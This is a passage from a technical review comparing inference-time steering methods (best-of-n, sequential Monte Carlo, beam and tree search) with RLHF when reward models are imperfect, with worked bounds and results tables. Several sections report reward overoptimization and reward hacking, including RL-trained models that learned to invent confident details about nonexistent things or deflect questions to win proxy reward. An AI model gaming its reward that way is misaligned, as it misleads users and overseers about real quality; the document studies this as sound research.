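*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* gives limits of this kind for a real system with 16-token blocks. As the number of candidates per block rose from 2 to 16, the limit rose from 2.9 to 27.7 nats, while the worst-case reward rose only from 0.68 to 1.27.

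The probability of a single answer can grow even more. Suppose a system follows N partial answers and selects among them k times. Without selection, the expected share of them that lead to a given answer is that answer's probability under the base model. One round of selection can at most turn a single copy into N copies, so it multiplies this share by at most N. After k rounds, the answer is at most N^k times as likely as under the base model, compared with at most N times for best-of-n. (Returning the top scorer at the end counts as another round.) This crude ceiling comes from a counting argument, not a published theorem, and assumes the most extreme selection at every step.

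Step-by-step selection can produce an overrated answer far more often than choosing among complete answers does. If such an answer consists of ten particular sentences, each of which the base model writes one time in 16, the base model produces the whole answer about once in a trillion draws. Picking the best of 16 complete answers returns it at most 16 times in a trillion. If the scorer always ranks these sentences first, picking the best of 16 at each step produces the full answer 1.2 per cent of the time, with the same number of generated tokens.

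The upper bound on the loss from reward error also grows. For best-of-n, it was √n · ε_RM. Replacing n with N^k gives a bound of over 10,000 in this example when ε_RM is 0.01, even though rewards range only from 0 to 1.

SMC with a fixed target can stay far below the ceiling because its intermediate scores cancel. With enough particles, an answer's probability is multiplied by exp(λ r̂)/Z. For scores between 0 and 1, this factor is at most about 148 at λ = 5, no matter how many steps the answer has.

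The particle filter of Puri and colleagues lacks this protection because its scores add up over the steps. With scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible factor after k steps is e^k, or about 22,000 after ten steps. Beam search has no fixed target to limit it.

### When dead ends outrank good beginnings

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how noisy scores misdirect a search. They call a partial answer viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every partial answer, because a model can always admit a mistake and start again. The argument makes more sense if "viable" means that the base model has a realistic chance of finishing correctly.

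In their model, the score of a partial answer is its true value plus a bounded bias plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The noise is independent between candidates, and both σ and the limit on the bias shrink towards the end of the answer. Suppose that N₊ candidates are viable and N₋ are dead ends, and let γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over a dead end before noise, in units of σ. If the search keeps only the top scorer, then for any number a,

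P(the search keeps a dead end) ≥ Φ(a)^N₊ · [1 − Φ(a + γ)^N₋]

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate's noise exceeds aσ. The bracket is the probability that at least one dead end has noise above (a + γ)σ, which is enough to beat them all. A weak base model makes both more likely, because it produces fewer viable candidates and more dead ends.

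Small risks accumulate over the steps because the search can't recover once every surviving partial answer is a dead end. A 2 per cent risk per step leaves an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten steps and a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty. Keeping w partial answers instead of one helps, because the search then fails only if w dead ends outrank every viable candidate. The theory assumes that scores become more reliable with depth, contrary to the abstract's claim that dead ends become more likely to get spuriously high scores. The chance that the search has already made a fatal choice still grows with depth.

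The extreme-value argument might suggest that more candidates make each choice worse. In this noise model, they can make it better. Suppose a quarter of the candidates are viable, their true value is 2σ higher than that of the dead ends, and there is no bias:

| Candidates per step | Chance of keeping a dead end at one step | Chance of surviving 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 2% |
| 16 | 6% | 29% |
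| 64 | 1.7% | 71% |

This is the light-tailed case from the discussion of best-of-n. Bias can reverse the pattern. If one candidate in a hundred is a dead end that the scorer wrongly rates above everything else, such a candidate appears 4 per cent of the time among 4 candidates and 47 per cent among 64.

Both patterns occur in experiments. Joo and Klabjan's ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-n in six of eight comparisons with a budget of 16, but in only three with a budget of 64. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found the opposite with two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. Guided search beat repeated sampling at small sample sizes but fell behind at large ones, which suggests systematic errors in the scores.

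### Keeping partial answers that differ

Maximin search, the remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose, changes which partial answers a beam search keeps. It assumes that a scorer makes similar errors on similar texts. A beam full of near-copies is then risky, because one error can inflate all their scores. The method chooses the set of m partial answers that maximises

(sum of their scores) − B · √(sum of K over all pairs)

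Here K measures how similar two texts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, using the process reward model's internal representations. The sum counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each text with itself. B limits how large the scorer's errors can be. If the errors are that small and smooth, the set's true total value is at least this amount, so the method maximises the worst case.

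For example, suppose a search can keep two of three candidates. Two are near-copies with scores of 0.90 and 0.89, and the third is unrelated and scores 0.75. With B = 0.3, the near-copies have a penalized total of 1.79 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.19. The best candidate and the unrelated one have a total of 1.65 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.23, so the search keeps that pair. The rule doesn't affect the choice of a single answer, because every answer has the same penalty on its own.

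Nobody knows B for a real scorer, so Joo and Klabjan estimate it separately for each problem from how much the step scores vary within an answer. This heuristic worked about as well as the best of four fixed values on 100 problems. The whole selection step added 0.27 per cent to the running time at a budget of 16.

They tested two small base models with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. Maximin search had the best accuracy in 14 of 16 settings, counting four ties, and never did worse than best-of-n. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary beam search, but the accuracies in their table give a lower range of 3 to 28 per cent. Most of the gain comes from AIME, where solving one more problem can raise accuracy by a large percentage. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the relative changes ranged from −0.2 to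 +6 per cent.

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the step scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 per cent of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9 and 5.4 per cent. The theory behind maximin search concerns errors that similar texts share, but the added noise was independent for each score. Maximin search was probably more robust because noisier scores raise the estimate of B, which makes the search rely less on the scores and more on variety. The test is also small, and the paper gives two different noise-free accuracies for ordinary beam search, 76 and 71 per cent.

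Another approach, *Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, uses a second model to estimate the uncertainty of each score and explores more where the scorer is likely to be unreliable. According to *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, the second model predicted unreliable scores well on data like its training data, but the search only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models and did worse on reasoning models.

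### Overconfident early scores in particle filtering

Giannone and colleagues argue that overconfident early scores cause weight collapse in the particle filter of Puri and colleagues. The filter keeps only a few openings before the scores are accurate enough to identify the good ones. When the weights are exp(score), this collapse must come from differences between scores, because overestimating every score by the same amount leaves the normalised weights unchanged.

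The scale of the scores therefore matters. If the filter used scores between 0 and 1 directly, the ESS could not drop below 79 per cent of N in a single step. Giannone and colleagues saw much lower values, so they probably used a wider scale. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) mention that filters often use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of a score p. On this scale, a particle with a score of 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of one with 0.5, and 11 times the weight of one with 0.9. Overconfidence is then dangerous, because small differences between scores near 1 become large differences in weight.

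Entropic Particle Filtering (ePF) evens out the weights when the ESS is low. At step t of T, it divides the scores by a temperature of

(N/ESS) · (1 − t/T)

before computing the weights. The method does this only in the first half of the answer and only when the ESS is at most half of N, which keeps the temperature at 1 or above. Suppose 16 particles have an ESS of 2 a tenth of the way through. The temperature is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, and a weight ratio of 99 shrinks to 1.9. The method doesn't correct for this later, so it changes the distribution that the filter approaches. Early scores simply count for less, which is reasonable if they are the least reliable.

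An optional addition, look-ahead modulation, generates one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and then discards the step's text. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles and five runs.

| Base model and year | Best-of-n | Particle filter | ePF | ePF with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
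| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

ePF beat the ordinary filter in six of the eight cases. Giannone and colleagues say that its advantage is largest with few particles, but their averages point the other way. When they gave more weight to the large budgets, ePF led in all eight cases, and when they gave more weight to the small ones, it led in only four. This makes sense, because a filter with two particles has little variety to preserve.

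The largest gain came with long answers. When Qwen3-1.7B could write up to 12,000 tokens per answer, ePF solved 38.9 per cent of the 2025 problems, compared with 28.8 per cent for best-of-n and 26.6 per cent for the ordinary filter. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, ePF had no advantage over the ordinary filter. The ordinary filter tended to converge on short answers, while ePF produced both short and long ones.

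Giannone and colleagues also found that runs with higher ESS solved more problems. This is weaker evidence that collapse causes failure, because on an easy problem most partial solutions may be good and get similar scores, which raises both ESS and accuracy. They acknowledge that ePF can't help if the reward model is consistently wrong.

### Returning to discarded text

Flattening the weights makes a filter less likely to delete a good partial answer, but any deletion is still permanent. Tran and colleagues keep every partial answer in a pool, so the search can go back to one it passed over. The pool grows by only N texts per step, and the system stores old ones as plain text, recomputing the model's internal state if the search returns to them.

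A search that keeps earlier partial answers in a pool can still get stuck if it always extends the M highest scorers. The M it has just extended stay in the pool and score at least as high as everything it passed over, so the next M always come from them and their continuations. An overrated partial answer can block the older ones forever. Subpool Selection avoids this by drawing a random part of the pool and extending the top scorers within it. The fraction drawn equals the pool's average score, so an average of 0.4 means the search considers 40 per cent of the pool. The selection is therefore more random when scores are lower.

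Tran and colleagues also built an SMC version that resamples from the whole pool. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Without a pool | With a pool |
|---|---|---|
| SMC | 49.1% (13,600 tokens) | 52.3% (17,600 tokens) |
| SMC with sharper weights | 51.1% (17,400 tokens) | 53.8% (17,300 tokens) |

The second row is the better test, because both methods generated about the same amount of text. Subpool Selection reached 54.7 per cent with 16,300 tokens, compared with 51.6 per cent for always extending the top scorers in the pool.

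The table also shows that sharper weights improved accuracy, whereas ePF improved it by flattening the weights. The two results may be compatible because the baseline methods differ. Tran and colleagues' ordinary SMC counts a high score only once and may select too weakly, while the filter that ePF modifies counts it again at every step and may select too strongly.

Backtracking doesn't correct the target. Tran and colleagues prove that, as the pool size N grows, their SMC version approaches a distribution defined by the process reward model's scores. If that model gives a wrong solution the highest score, a larger pool makes the search find that solution more reliably.

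### Tree search against best-of-n

Cinquin and colleagues compared best-of-8 with several kinds of tree search on 23 sets of maths problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, with its associated 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored at the end | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 |
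| Best of 6 at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although the differences for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't statistically significant. At least one of the eight answers was right 79.8 per cent of the time, so the base model often generated right answers that the reward model didn't rank first. Raising the number of candidates at each step from 6 to 20 didn't help.

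The methods that rely most on intermediate scores did worst. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring text in the tree, and it reached a complete answer only 53 per cent of the time. Monte Carlo tree search finishes each branch and uses only the final scores to decide where to explore. One multiple-choice test lowered its average, because it scored 31.7 per cent there compared with 74.0 for best-of-8. Without that test, it would be slightly ahead of best-of-8, but it used about eleven times the computation.

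Joo and Klabjan cite the study by Cinquin and colleagues as showing that tree search falls further behind best-of-n as the search gets deeper. Cinquin and colleagues found that scores correlate less with correctness farther from the end of the answer. They offer this as an explanation for tree search's poor results, but they don't report how the accuracy gap changes with depth.

### Why the comparisons disagree

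These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which SMC beat best-of-n. The table gives SMC's lead over best-of-n, in percentage points, for different base models and benchmarks.

| Experiment | How it selects | Lead over best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues, MATH500 | Resampling | 3 to 16 |
| Giannone and colleagues, AIME, ordinary filter | Resampling | 0.2 to 6 |
| Tran and colleagues, SMC | Resampling | −0.7 and 0.9 |
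| Tran and colleagues, beam search | Hard pruning | −0.5 and 1.6 |
| Joo and Klabjan, beam search | Hard pruning | −3 to 2 |
| Cinquin and colleagues, beam search | Hard pruning | −0.8 |

How a method selects partial answers is unlikely to explain most of the differences. Resampling looks better than hard pruning overall, perhaps because it gives low-scoring partial answers some chance of survival, whereas hard pruning always removes them. But when Tran and colleagues tested both with the same base models and reward model, beam search did slightly better than SMC on average.

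The reward model alone can't explain the differing results either, because Cinquin, Tran and Giannone and their colleagues all used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. How well the reward model suits the base model, and how often the base model is right without help, may matter more. Puri and colleagues' method beat best-of-n by 13 to 16 points with general-purpose Llama models, but by 3 to 4 points with specialised Qwen models. Step-by-step selection can make rare answers vastly more likely, which helps most when the right answers are rare and the scores distinguish them from wrong ones. Cinquin and colleagues tested a specialised maths model, which left less room for guidance to improve the results.

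Best-of-n may do better than SMC when answers are longer, but the evidence is weak. On AIME 2024, SMC scored below best-of-n with both of the models that Tran and colleagues report in detail. On AIME 2025, the ordinary filter scored above best-of-n with a limit of 4,000 tokens but below it with a limit of 12,000. In all three cases where best-of-n led, the gap was smaller than one problem out of 30.

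Finally, methods that use the same number of candidates can use different amounts of computation. With 32 particles, Tran and colleagues' SMC generated 22 per cent more tokens than best-of-32 with one base model and 55 per cent more with the other. Giannone and colleagues' comparison on MATH500 and three other benchmarks has a different flaw. Their filter used a process reward model while best-of-n used a reward model for complete answers, so some of the filter's lead may come from the better scorer.

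## Steering at inference or training with RLHF

RLHF changes the language model's weights, so the trained model can answer without any scoring. RLHF and SMC have the same target distribution in theory, but in practice RLHF can move the model much further from where it started, and its mistakes are harder to undo.

### RLHF step by step

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, which produces the base model π_ref. They then train a reward model on comparisons. The third stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which in one common version works like this:

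1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current model π write several answers to each.
2. Score each answer with the reward model and subtract a charge of (1/λ) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).
3. Compare each net score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with above-average net scores become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

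Suppose the first batch for the notebook problem contains two short wrong answers (reward 0.2 each), a right answer (0.7) and the wrong answer $48 (1.0). The model is still identical to the base model, so the penalty for diverging from it is zero. The right answer's reward exceeds the average of the other three by 0.23, and the $48 answer's exceeds it by 0.63. Training therefore reinforces both answers, but it reinforces $48 more strongly.

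### Training and SMC share a target

The average penalty in step 2 is KL(π ‖ π_ref)/λ, so the average net score is the objective F(π) from the first section, averaged over prompts. If the model could represent any distribution for every prompt, training could optimize each prompt's distribution separately, and the optimum for each would be the tilted target.

A perfectly trained model and a perfect SMC sampler with the same λ would therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities, and overoptimize equally. In the notebook problem at λ = 20, both would be right 11 per cent of the time. (Replacing KL with a chi-square penalty changes the target for both.)

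The choice of λ for steering should also account for any earlier RLHF, because the effects of the two methods add. Tilting a distribution by exp(λ₁ r̂) and then by exp(λ₂ r̂) is the same as tilting it once with λ₁ + λ₂. If ideal RLHF has trained the notebook model at λ = 5, steering it at λ = 5 with the same reward model gives the target for λ = 10, and accuracy falls from 85 to 71 per cent.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using Best-of-Poisson to preview RLHF at different strengths without training a model for each. This only works for mild training, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence from the base model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained with λ = 200 (1/λ = 0.005) on scores measured in standard deviations. If the scores for one prompt were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the optimal policy would be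 λ²σ²/2 = 5,000 nats from the base model. After 600 steps their models had moved only 112 to 261 nats and the proxy reward was still rising, so they were probably still far from the optimum. λ alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a training run has selected for the proxy reward.

### What training does differently

RLHF changes weights that all prompts share, so a behavior that raises the score on some prompts can spread to others, including prompts that no reward model scored. With best-of-n, a mistake affects one answer, and the developer can stop such mistakes by lowering n or replacing the reward model. After RLHF, the mistake stays in the weights until further training removes it.

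Training also reinforces the tricks it samples. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates. With best-of-16, the trick appears among the samples for a given prompt 0.16 per cent of the time. A training run like that of Wang and colleagues, with 64 prompts and eight answers to each at every step, generates about 307,000 answers. The trick would appear about 30 times even if it never became more common, and each appearance makes it more likely to appear again. Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁹ samples to move 112 nats from the base model. The earlier bound on best-of-n's loss from reward error relied on no answer becoming more than n times as likely as under the base model, and training has no such limit.

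A model that falls short of the optimum may also lose variety. By the identity from the first section, its shortfall in F is KL(π ‖ π_λ)/λ. Suppose the target splits its probability equally between two kinds of answer and the trained model gives only one of them. The KL divergence is log 2, so at λ = 200 the shortfall is 0.0035 standard deviations of reward. Recovering the other kind of answer would therefore barely improve the training objective. Machine-learning researchers call this tendency to settle on one kind of answer mode-seeking.

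### The first gold-reward experiments

Comparisons of the two methods usually start from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with RL, usually without a KL penalty.

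They fitted the gain in gold reward as a function of d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref):

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- RL: d(a − b·log d)

Here a (α in the paper) is the initial benefit and b (β in the paper) is the rate at which overoptimization erodes it. Each method has its own values of a and b. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
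| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger reward models had a smaller b for both methods. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

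Adding a KL penalty to RL didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal selection

RL needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The chain rule for KL shows why:

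KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the two distributions of scores + average KL among answers with the same score

Best-of-n selects samples only by their scores, so the second term is zero. Training also changes the text in ways unrelated to the score. If a trained model always uses one of two synonyms that were equally likely before training, and does so in 100 places, the KL rises by 100 × log 2 = 69 nats, even if neither reward changes. At equal KL, RL has therefore usually selected less strongly on the proxy than best-of-n has.

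When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike. RL started with a larger gap between the rewards but peaked at a higher gold reward. The methods should still differ somewhat at equal proxy reward, because best-of-n returns the base model's usual answers at each score, whereas training can find better or worse answers with the same score.

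### What newer experiments change

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with small open models. Their gold reward averages two reward models with 8 billion parameters, and judges from another model family agreed with it on about 86 per cent of pairs. They measure the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't confirm:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in proxy reward)

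An index of 0 means all of the gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and a value above 1 means the gold reward has fallen. The table gives the index for two language models, each trained or steered with two reward models.

| Language model, reward model | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
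| Llama, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama, Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

At 4 nats, RL wasted a smaller share than best-of-n in three of the four cases. But best-of-n needs about 150 samples to reach 4 nats, while RL reaches it at the very start of training, and in a pilot run RL passed it before the first scheduled check. The result therefore doesn't show that RL is safer. Comparing the methods at equal proxy gain would be more informative.

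Training can still improve a model when the capture index is high. The Qwen model trained with the Qwen reward model gained about 1.2 standard deviations of gold reward.

The main difference from the 2022 results is that gold reward didn't clearly rise and then fall under either best-of-n or RL. With best-of-n, it didn't decline up to n = 256. Under RL it levelled off, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. With a looser penalty of 0.001, it fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at 0.01 and 0.05, though each of these settings had only one run.

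The plateau may also be the flat top of the older curve. In one run the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600. If KL grew in proportion to the number of steps, the RL formula predicts that only 3 per cent of the gain, or about 0.04 standard deviations, would be lost by the end. A decline that small would be easy to miss, so it would take longer runs to tell a plateau from a slow fall.

Declines under best-of-n haven't disappeared either. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, report that a standard reward model led to reward hacking as KL grew, while their design, which scores answers with a small number of non-negative factors, stayed in line with the gold reward. Their evidence for RLHF is weaker than it looks. They report that training with their reward model raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2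 points for one language model and 6.6 for another, but averaging the eight scores in their table gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2.

### Habits that training creates

Wang and colleagues also tested what the models had learned by asking them 300 ordinary factual questions and roughly 300 about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Questions of the second kind were rare in the training prompts.

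| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before RL | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen reward | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama reward | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before RL | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen reward | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama reward | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained with it almost always invented them. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and the models trained with it explained how to look something up instead of answering. Both behaviours carried over to questions unlike most of the training prompts.

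To measure the effect of formatting, the researchers removed headings and lists from answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the unearned reward in the Qwen model trained with the Qwen reward model, but none under best-of-n, which can only choose among answers the base model generates.

### Does SMC avoid overoptimization in image generation?

In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) claim that SMC can match or exceed the rewards of fine-tuned image models without those models' overoptimization. They steered the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards high scores from a model of aesthetic ratings or from PickScore, a model of human preferences. They then scored the images with reward models not used for steering and measured how varied the images were.

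Kim and colleagues generate an image from noise with a population of particles:

1. For each particle, propose a slightly less noisy image, shifted in the direction that raises the reward.
2. Estimate the finished image in one step and score the estimate.
3. Compute how likely the proposed change is under the original model.
4. Weight the particles by both quantities and resample.
5. Repeat, raising λ gradually from 0 to its final value.

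Increasing λ gradually, known as tempering, keeps rough early reward estimates from dominating the selection. In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), the intermediate target at noise level t is the original distribution times exp(λ_t × estimated reward), and the output approaches the usual tilted target as the number of particles grows.

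Kim and colleagues report that SMC scored higher than all the fine-tuned models they tested on both target rewards. Fine-tuning for the aesthetic score reduced variety and lowered scores from reward models that weren't being optimized, while SMC preserved both.

SMC and training have the same ideal target, so a difference in targets can't explain why SMC does better. Kim and colleagues blame mode-seeking in training, and *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) adds that the reward model's gradients are unreliable. Both explanations concern training that misses its target, so the experiments support SMC as a better sampler but don't show that the target is safe. The reward models that weren't used for optimization provide a useful check, but they may share some of the same errors.

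Only part of the method carries over to text. An ordinary language model writes discrete tokens, so the system can't shift them slightly along a gradient. The model also has no one-step estimate of the finished answer, so the system needs a trained process reward model or extra continuations to score a partial answer. Diffusion language models are closer to the image case because they predict all the missing tokens at once. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) treats sampling from them and from image models as the same problem.

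Tempering works for any language model. If V̂ at step t is exp(λ_t × predicted score), the intermediate scores still cancel and the final target doesn't change. Suppose two particles have a predicted score of 0.6, and one's score rises to 0.8 while the other's stays the same. At a constant λ of 5, that particle gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. If λ_t rises from 2 to 3 at that step, it gets only 1.8 times the weight. Entropic Particle Filtering also weakens early selection, but it changes the target.

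The claim about overoptimization is less well supported for text. The two gold-reward studies compared RL with best-of-n, not with SMC, and the maths experiments with SMC mostly measured accuracy rather than the gap between proxy and true reward.

### Best-of-n under a safety limit

Chittepu and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on a task with two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, LARA, replaces the reward with

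r̂(x, y) − m · ĉ(x, y)

where ĉ is a second model's estimate of how harmful the answer is, and m sets how much harm counts. Under the tilted target, the expected harm never rises as m increases, so a simple search finds the smallest m that meets a chosen limit. The search used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers to each.

With two 3-billion-parameter base models, best-of-20 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any inference-time method. For the Llama model, separate reward and cost models scored best-of-20's answers as more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods about equally. Safe-RLHF, which trains with RL under a similar limit on harm, had the best overall balance with both kinds of judge. The separate reward model scored answers from token-by-token guidance as less helpful than the unsteered model's.

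The experiment also shows how the base model limits steering. With m = 0, best-of-20 had an average harm score of −3.50, where lower is better. Raising m to 0.6 lowered the score to −4.13, but raising it to 17 lowered the score only to −4.52, so a limit of −5 was out of reach. If harm scores were normally distributed, increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 200 would lower the average best score by only 0.9 standard deviations.

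These results don't test whether best-of-n is safer than RLHF at high strength. Best-of-20 stays within about 2 nats of the base model, and the study didn't examine how true quality changes with n.

### When to steer and when to train

Training uses less compute than steering if there are many queries and the reward model rarely changes. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per query, so after about 20,000 queries it has generated as many extra answers as the 600-step training run. Training needs more queries than that to use less compute, because it also has to update the weights and developers rarely get the settings right in one run. Steering suits a reward that differs between users or changes often, since switching to a new reward model takes effect immediately.

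The base model's abilities matter as much as compute. Steering works well if good answers appear regularly among the candidates. If they are too rare, training can build the necessary skills in stages, provided the reward model gives higher scores for partial progress. A developer can also combine the approaches, as in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, by searching for good, varied samples and training the model to produce them directly. This moves the computation for search into training, along with any errors in the reward.

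With an untested reward model, best-of-n with a small n is more cautious than training because it limits how far the output can move from the original model's, and the developer can reverse it at once. Training is easier to justify when true rewards are available during the run. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random share of training answers and subtracted a penalty from the rewards of those that the proxy had greatly overrated. Checking 20 per cent of answers with small penalties raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 66.6 to 71.4 per cent. Checking 2 per cent with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2 per cent. Penalising length and taking the lower of two reward models' scores each reduced it to about 61 per cent.

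Retraining the reward model on new outputs can help both methods, because annotators then label the kinds of answers where selection is causing errors. About ten in 1,000 answers from the notebook base model are $48 answers, compared with about 890 in 1,000 from the tilted target at λ = 20. An annotator who checks the answers from the tilted target will find the flaw immediately.

For RLHF, Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model before each, the gold reward is

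d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

which is b·d·log k more than with a single reward model. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also implies that doubling the number of rounds doubles the highest achievable gain, which can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect it to fail when the stages become too short. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) in which repeated rounds reduced overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

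## Predicting failure as the reward model weakens

Even if nobody changes the reward model, it may overrate a larger share of answers when a developer switches to a new base model or users start asking a new kind of question. The damage depends on the steering method. The differences between methods are easy to calculate in an example with a single adjustable error rate.

### A small share of false high scorers

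Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.9. A share e are false high scorers, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The rest score 0 on both. (The long, wrong answer with a top score in the example from Yu and colleagues was a real false high scorer.) Best-of-n succeeds if the candidates include a good answer and no false high scorer, which has probability

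(1 − e)ⁿ − (0.9 − e)ⁿ

The tilted target gives a good answer with probability

0.1·exp(0.9λ) / (0.1·exp(0.9λ) + e·exp(λ) + 0.9 − e)

which peaks where exp(λ) = 9(0.9 − e)/e. The table gives the share of good answers at the best settings for each e, and at n = 44 and λ = 9, the best settings for e = 0.001.

| e | Best n | Good at best n | Good at n = 44 | Best λ | Good at best λ | Good at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
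| 0.001 | 44 | 95% | 95% | 9.0 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 23 | 73% | 64% | 6.7 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 40% | 10% | 5.0 | 52% | 45% |

A developer who keeps n = 44 while e rises to 0.05 gets no more good answers than without steering. The share of good answers falls more slowly under the tilted target because at λ = 9 a false high scorer has only 2.5 times the weight of a good answer, whereas best-of-n always picks a false high scorer over a good answer. The slower decline depends on the small gap between their scores. If good answers scored 0.5, a false high scorer would have 90 times the weight of a good answer.

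At e = 0.01, the accuracy of best-of-n falls to 37 per cent at n = 100 and below 1 per cent at n = 500. The accuracy of the tilted target falls to 58 per cent at λ = 20 and 6 per cent at λ = 50. Between λ = 6.7 and λ = 20, accuracy drops by 24 points while the effective sample size falls from about 11 to 5 per cent of the candidates, so the drop is hard to detect from the effective sample size.

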